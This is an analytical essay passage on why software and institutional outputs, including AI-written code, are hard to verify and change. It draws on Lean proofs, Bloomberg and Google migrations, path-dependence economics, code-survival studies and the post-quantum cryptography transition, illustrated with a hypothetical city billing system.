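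The result can also depend on software outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a security firm's joke proof that used a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled version. The mismatch produces a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that requires readers to trust the compiler too. Lean can list such additions, so a careful reader would have seen this one. Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that reading source code does not settle what a program does, since the compiler may add something the source does not contain. The usual response is to rebuild the program with independently made tools and compare the results.

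People and AI systems that reviewed the Collatz "disproof" could see that it was a cheat. In the discussion of *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, one participant predicts that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers, and another disputes this. Even if that happens, a small kernel that many people attack and repair is far easier to inspect than 43 million lines.

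### Whether it is the right statement

Even a perfect checker would establish only the statement it was given, and that statement could be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) found such an error in libcrux, a cryptography library whose makers had used formal verification. The firm was in a dispute with those makers, but anyone can check the arithmetic. One line of the specification, the formal description of what the code should do, divides a number by $2^d$ and rounds the result. Rounding to the nearest whole number requires first adding half the divisor, $2^{d-1}$, but the specification added 1,664.

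With $d = 4$, the divisor is 16 and the right number to add is 8. Dividing 3,329 should then give 208, but the specification gives 312. A proof that the code matched this specification could have been valid even though the specification was wrong. But the mistake was in one short line, where a person could find it without reading the rest of the library.

The city's statement about its bills has a subtler weakness. It refers to the usual bill, which is calculated by a function that includes estimates from broken meters. The software can satisfy the statement for every household and still overcharge the one whose average has gradually risen to $120. To prevent this, the city would have to define a usual bill and then a valid reading. Each definition makes the specification longer and harder for a person to judge, although it should remain much shorter than the code.

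Mathematicians have an advantage here because they agree on what a finite simple group is, and they had settled the statement of the classification long before anyone formalised its proof. People in a city often disagree about what the billing rules should achieve, and sometimes they discover what they wanted only after receiving a bill that seems strange.

### Documents and institutions

Most of what services leave behind has no formal specification. A proof assistant can't check whether a drafted regulation is fair or whether a report gives the council a balanced picture of its options. Software may be able to check parts of such texts, such as the sums in a budget, but people have to check the rest by reading it.

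People who inspect these outputs have also lost one of their quickest ways to decide what to read closely. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers of scientific papers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which was harmless while good writing was hard to produce. AI now lets anyone produce it, so the paper proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. A council clerk who sorts reports by how carefully written they seem has the same problem.

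AI can also help people read documents. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when the AI conference AAAI tried AI reviews of its papers, 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful, but 49.4% said the AI review had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Documents usually have no kernel to check them, so somebody has to assess whether the reviewers' judgements are right.

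Institutions can be even harder to inspect, because some of what has accumulated isn't written down. When the council moved the payment deadline to the end of the quarter to suit the billing software, it published the new date, but the reason may exist only in a few clerks' memories. An engineer who later wanted to know whether the city still needed that deadline would have to find one of those clerks and ask.

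## Can people still change what has accumulated?

Suppose the engineer finds the right clerk and learns that the quarterly payment deadline dates from a way of grouping accounts that the billing software no longer uses. By now, residents have set up bank transfers around the date, the welfare office times its payments to it, and the treasurer plans the city's cash by it. The engineer knows why the deadline exists but still can't change it without the agreement of the people who rely on it.

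An old output is hard to change mostly because other code and people's habits depend on it, and less because of its own complexity. Even a single line that anyone can read may be the hardest one in the repository to change if enough depends on it.

### What 200 dependents cost

As an illustration, suppose AI services have added 10,000 outputs to the city's systems, and 2% of them rely on the function that rounds water charges. Changing what the function returns then affects

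$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$$

dependents. If a person needs three hours to adapt each one, the work takes 600 hours. If AI cuts that to six minutes, it takes 20. This is the arithmetic behind Drexler's expectation that inherited software will become cheap to replace, and for the rewriting alone it is convincing.

Somebody also has to test each dependent and agree on the change with its owner. We assume this takes an hour per dependent, and that the city spends another 100 hours rehearsing the switch and standing by in case it fails.

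| | Rewriting | Testing and agreement | The switch | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dependents, people rewrite them | 600 | 200 | 100 | 900 |
| 200 dependents, AI rewrites them | 20 | 200 | 100 | 320 |
| 2,000 dependents, AI rewrites them | 200 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,300 |

AI cuts the time spent on rewriting by a factor of 30, but the time for the whole change by a factor of less than three. The last row assumes that AI has also made the city's outputs ten times as numerous, and that 2% of them still rely on the function. The change then takes more time than it did when people rewrote everything by hand. If AI also cut testing and agreement to 15 minutes each, the last total would fall to 800 hours, so the total depends heavily on whether those tasks get faster too.

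The risk of interruption also grows with the number of dependents. If each adapted dependent has a 1-in-500 chance of failing in a way the tests miss, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 33% with 200 dependents and 98% with 2,000. Faster rewriting doesn't reduce this risk unless it also makes the changes more reliable.

### Large migrations at Bloomberg and Google

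*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns in which the financial data company used AI to modernise old software. One moved C++ projects to a standard build system, which assembles a program from its source files. The other changed how Python programs package the outside code they need. The researchers checked the results at least two months after the AI pipeline had opened each pull request.

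| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The teams that owned the software had to review, test and deploy each change, and most of the time they did not decide whether to accept it. The pipeline could compile and test a C++ project before anyone saw the change. A Python change could pass every automatic check and then fail when its owners ran the program, so the owners carried more of the risk. Corchero and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between the two campaigns, though they also differed in other ways.

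These migrations were low-priority, with no deadline or security reason, and Bloomberg does complete urgent ones. The team estimated that making the 729 merged changes by hand would have taken well over a thousand person-days. Most of that work would probably have stayed in the backlog. In 34 of the 51 Python repositories where owners rejected the AI's change, they later did the migration themselves, and in 14 of those they reused most of what the AI had written.

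Google reports larger savings. Ziftci and Codecasa (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe 39 migrations by three developers over twelve months. The model generated about 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the migrations took half as long as earlier manual ones. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) counts a migration as a success if AI saves at least half the time, measured from finding the places to change through to rollout. Newer models may save more. But Google keeps its code in one shared repository, and Corchero and colleagues point out that a single change there can update everything affected at once. Bloomberg's campaigns needed the consent of many owners, and the city would too, because the bank and the welfare office maintain their own dependent systems.

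The city has to find the dependents before it can adapt them. At Bloomberg, source code alone didn't show which programs were in use or which parts they loaded while running, so the Python pipeline also used records from live systems. The engineers came to consider these records essential, although they never ran a controlled comparison. The city could keep similar records of its own software, but they wouldn't include a spreadsheet that somebody at the welfare office updates by hand from the printed bills.

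### Why early choices stick

Economists call it path dependence when early and perhaps accidental choices shape what people choose long afterwards. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as an example. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Once many people had learned it, a better layout would have had trouble gaining users.

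Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave a mathematical account. Suppose the billing software can store charges either as rounded figures (A) or as exact ones (B). A new function would work better with exact figures, but each format becomes more useful as more functions share it. The job writing the function will still choose rounded figures if

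$$a + r\,n_A > b + r\,n_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{r}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the values of the two formats to this function on their own merits, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of functions already using them, and $r$ is the benefit from each existing user. Economists call this last effect increasing returns. If exact figures are worth 10 points more and each existing user adds half a point, rounded figures become the better choice once they have over 20 more users than exact figures.

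Rounded figures can take the lead by chance, if the first few requests happen to suit them, and every similar job then adds to that lead. Once the lead reaches 200, somebody would have to make exact figures worth another 90 points before the next job would use them. Each job has done its own task sensibly, and none needed a goal about the year 2040. Arthur's mechanism can therefore make small choices lean the same way even when the jobs run on unrelated models and the client measures the right thing.

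Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that few of the famous cases were costly mistakes. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reexamined the evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster and found it weak. August Dvorak himself may have been involved in the best-known trial, and a later government study found no advantage in retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguished choices that merely last from choices that people could have improved on at the time for less than the improvement was worth. They doubted that the second kind was common, partly because anyone who owns a better product can profit by helping people switch.

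Their test is useful for the billing software. Suppose that rounding up costs each of 100,000 households an average of half a cent a month, or $6,000 a year in all. At $60 an hour, the 900-hour change costs $54,000, which residents' savings would match after nine years. The 320-hour change costs $19,200, which they would match after about three. Leaving the line alone may therefore have been reasonable before AI and less so afterwards. The fact that it lasted doesn't prove that anyone was trapped.

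But the city gains the money that residents lose here, so an economist looking for waste might find hardly any. The billing department would have to spend $19,200 to reduce the city's income. In judging influence, it matters who pays and whether they can bring about a change.

### How long AI-written code lasts

If AI-written code were unusually hard to change, we might see signs of it in the histories of software projects. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, with each pull request weighted equally.

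When the researchers gave each line equal weight instead, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance. They show why the weighting matters with a hypothetical project. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. People have changed 91% of the code if each line counts equally, but 1% if each pull request does.

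Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and also found no clear difference in how soon agents' and human lines changed. But bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, and after 180 days they had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. When the agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a bug fix were about 8% higher. Projects that merged more changes without review tended to need more work on their agents' code.

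These results depend heavily on the method of measurement. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of the comparison. Code from agents that a developer supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would explain. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, whether the code outlasted human code depended on the method. They also found that Xia and Miller's result about repairs depends on how commits are classified by purpose, so the 49% is best taken as provisional. In every version, people made most of the changes to agents' code.

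People seem to change AI-written code about as readily as human code, at least in its first year. That counts against the idea that it becomes hard to change as soon as it is added. But a line can survive because it works, because nobody has found its fault, or because nobody dares to touch it, and these studies can't fully separate those cases. They also didn't count how much other code depended on the code they tracked. *Will It Survive?* also found that files with many recent changes tend to change again sooner, so an average over busy projects is a poor guide to a rounding function that has sat untouched for years while 200 others came to rely on it.

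### An argument about technical debt

Technical debt is the future work that a shortcut creates. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* that AI agents produce an especially troublesome form of it because they forget why they did things. In one imagined case, two parts of a program expect different kinds of number, and an agent adds an odd rounding step to make them fit. Months later, another agent finds the step, takes it for a legal or technical requirement, and builds something more complicated around it. After this happens enough times, nobody can tell which parts the program needs.

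This would turn a removable workaround into one with dependents, and it's easy to picture in the billing software. Measurements of how often it happens are mixed so far. Xia and Miller's higher repair rate is some evidence for it. They also cite a study by He and colleagues of 807 GitHub projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Those projects sped up for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way, which eventually slowed them down.

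However, the first study by Rahman and colleagues found that bug fixes made up only a slightly larger share of the commits that changed agents' code (35.6%) than of those that changed human code (32.5%). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that the share of pull requests that developers undid did not rise at a software firm where output per developer had doubled. None of this tests the mechanism itself. A direct test would remove the original cause of a workaround, give the code to a series of new agents, and count how often they kept the workaround and built on it.

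### Replacing cryptography that people know to be vulnerable

In the internet's move to new cryptography, people know exactly what they want to replace. Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no previous contact agree on a secret key, and lets a website prove its identity with a digital signature. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would break the common methods if anyone built a large enough quantum computer.

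Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes what followed. Researchers held the first international workshop on quantum-resistant methods in 2006. The US standards institute NIST opened a competition in 2016, chose four of 82 submissions in 2022, and published the first three standards in August 2024. In October 2025, more than half of the traffic that people sent through Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used the new methods for agreeing on keys. heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* later reported a share of over 65%.

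That half of the job went fairly smoothly because a browser and a server negotiate a method each time they connect, so both can add a new one while keeping the old one for everybody else. Signatures are harder to change because a website's certificate also involves the authority that signed it and every browser that has to accept it. Cloudflare's schedule for switching signatures runs in stages until 2029. Cloudflare also expects "a long tail of difficult and costly upgrades" beyond websites, in things like satellites, pacemakers and dishwashers.

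The US government has the same problem on a larger scale. In a June memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026) requires federal agencies to reduce as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030. The memorandum schedules signatures on the most important systems for 2031 and the remaining systems for 2035. The agencies' inventories already list old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, and under the memorandum, agencies are to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that can't support the new methods.

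AI then made the switch more urgent. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards. But both said they would finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, rather than "several years out" as they had previously expected.

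If they succeed, much of the earlier delay was a matter of priorities. That would support Drexler's side, because it suggests that people can replace deep infrastructure quickly once they have a strong enough reason. So far, though, it is only a promise from two rich companies with very capable AI and control over their own systems. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology firms had called for a faster move without naming a date. In the same week, the National Security Agency advised operators of sensitive US systems to identify equipment they can't patch. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

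The 30-year delay between Shor's algorithm and the first standards was defensible. According to the memorandum, nobody is yet known to have a quantum computer powerful enough, and switching in 1995 would have meant relying on methods that hardly anyone had tried to break. Even the new methods are open to doubt. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that other research from Anthropic had just weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though without a practical attack.

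So people knew of the danger in 1994, had standard replacements in 2024, and may still be installing them in 2035. They set dates in between and changed them when the danger looked closer. This shows that infrastructure can be hard to replace even when no agent defends it. Replacing it means finding the old methods, testing new ones, buying equipment and getting many owners to switch. Because people built the old systems, their slow replacement isn't evidence that AI's outputs are especially hard to change.

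The cryptographers' task is easier than the city's in one respect, because an appendix to the memorandum lists the vulnerable algorithms by name, whereas nobody has such a list for a fault spread over 1,000 billing jobs. Some effects outlast even a complete replacement. An attacker who recorded encrypted messages before the switch can still decrypt them once a method exists.

### Building in the means of change

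Drexler's side can reply that people should design for revision from the start. Cryptographers call this agility, which Vought describes as being able to switch algorithms with minimal disruption. A program reads the name of its algorithm from a settings file, so an administrator can change it without a new release. Two computers agree on a method they both support. Operators must also be able to turn off old methods, because otherwise an attacker may force a connection to use a weak one. According to Otto, the agency now advises that being able to replace a method is as important as the method's strength.

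The city could borrow most of this, and it already has version history. An engineer can use it to restore an old line of code in a minute or so, but that doesn't recall bills already sent, and later code may fail with the old figures. Version history is therefore most useful in the first weeks after a change, before much depends on it.

Modular parts can reduce the number of dependents that have to be changed. If 200 functions get the charge from one module, and none copies its arithmetic, the city can rewrite the inside of the module without touching the functions. Changing what the result means is harder. Programmers also know from experience that, with enough users, somebody will come to rely on nearly everything a module does, including its mistakes.

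Wang and colleagues would loosen these boundaries. They argue that hiding a module's workings suits the limits of human memory but deprives AI agents of context, though they grant that it also controls dependencies. In place of fixed boundaries, they propose a risk score for each module $n_i$:

$$V(n_i) = \alpha\,D_{in}(n_i) + \beta\,\omega(n_i)$$

$D_{in}$ measures how much other code depends on the module, $\omega$ measures how often the module's state has changed, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. Agents would prefer to make changes where the score is low. This seems prudent for any single job, but over 1,000 jobs it could leave the rounding function untouched because so much code relies on it, while patches accumulate around it. The city would need to schedule work on its high-scoring modules separately.

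Expiry dates reverse the usual burden. Normally somebody has to act to remove an old permission or exception, but if it expires, somebody has to act to keep it. The access key for job 40 could lapse after a day. Wang and colleagues suggest a gradual version for workarounds, in which a weight fades once the cause has gone:

$$M_t = M_0\,e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

$M_0$ is the initial weight, $\Delta t$ is the time elapsed since then, and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. With a half-life of 30 days, an eighth of the weight is left after 90 days. Agents would then treat a low weight as a sign that they can delete the workaround. The danger is that they could delete code that is still needed, but only rarely. For example, a correction that matters only for the annual accounts could look obsolete for eleven months of the year.

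People also need to practice reverting. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving that state than to recovering or giving it up. They call rollback "the rarest capability". Twice a year, the city could run the previous version of its billing software on a copy of the current database and check that the bank still accepts the payment file. If the bank rejects it, the city learns this before a failure forces it to revert.

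### Who has the authority and the motive

All of this takes work now and saves work later, if at all. Suppose isolating the rounding rule takes 40 extra hours and would save 300 hours if the city ever changed the rule. With a 10% chance of a change, the expected saving is 30 hours, so the work isn't worth doing. With a 30% chance, the expected saving is 90 hours, so it's well worth doing. When the job runs, nobody knows which functions will gain 200 dependents, so the city can't isolate only the important ones. AI may settle many such cases by making the isolation work much cheaper.

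Even when the savings would exceed the cost, they may not go to whoever pays. The billing department would fund the 40 hours from this year's budget, but the saving might go to whoever runs the department in 2035. Corchero and colleagues describe the same difficulty at Bloomberg, where the team that receives a change has to review it and take the risk, while the benefit is long-term and spread widely. A supplier that earns money from maintaining the code may prefer that it stay hard to change. The city could use its tests on delivery to encourage AI jobs to produce code that is easy to replace, for instance by swapping the new module for a substitute and seeing what breaks.

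The federal memorandum deals with this partly by making all of an agency's leaders, not only its technology officers, responsible for the migration. It also gives each agency 120 days to submit a plan. The city could similarly name one officer with a budget for revisions and the power to call in the departments that depend on a component. That officer still couldn't order the bank to change its interface, and only the council could move the payment deadline.

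In *The Platform*, Drexler expects AI to help with this stage by monitoring how systems perform, recognising problems and collecting feedback from people. He adds that improving a system also requires choices. AI might find all 200 dependents of the rounding function, draft the changes and test them over a weekend, but the function would still round up if nobody with the authority to approve the changes had a reason to do so. Residents who lose half a cent a month are unlikely to give officials a reason, and a city that needs fewer clerks has fewer employees who could raise the problem for them.
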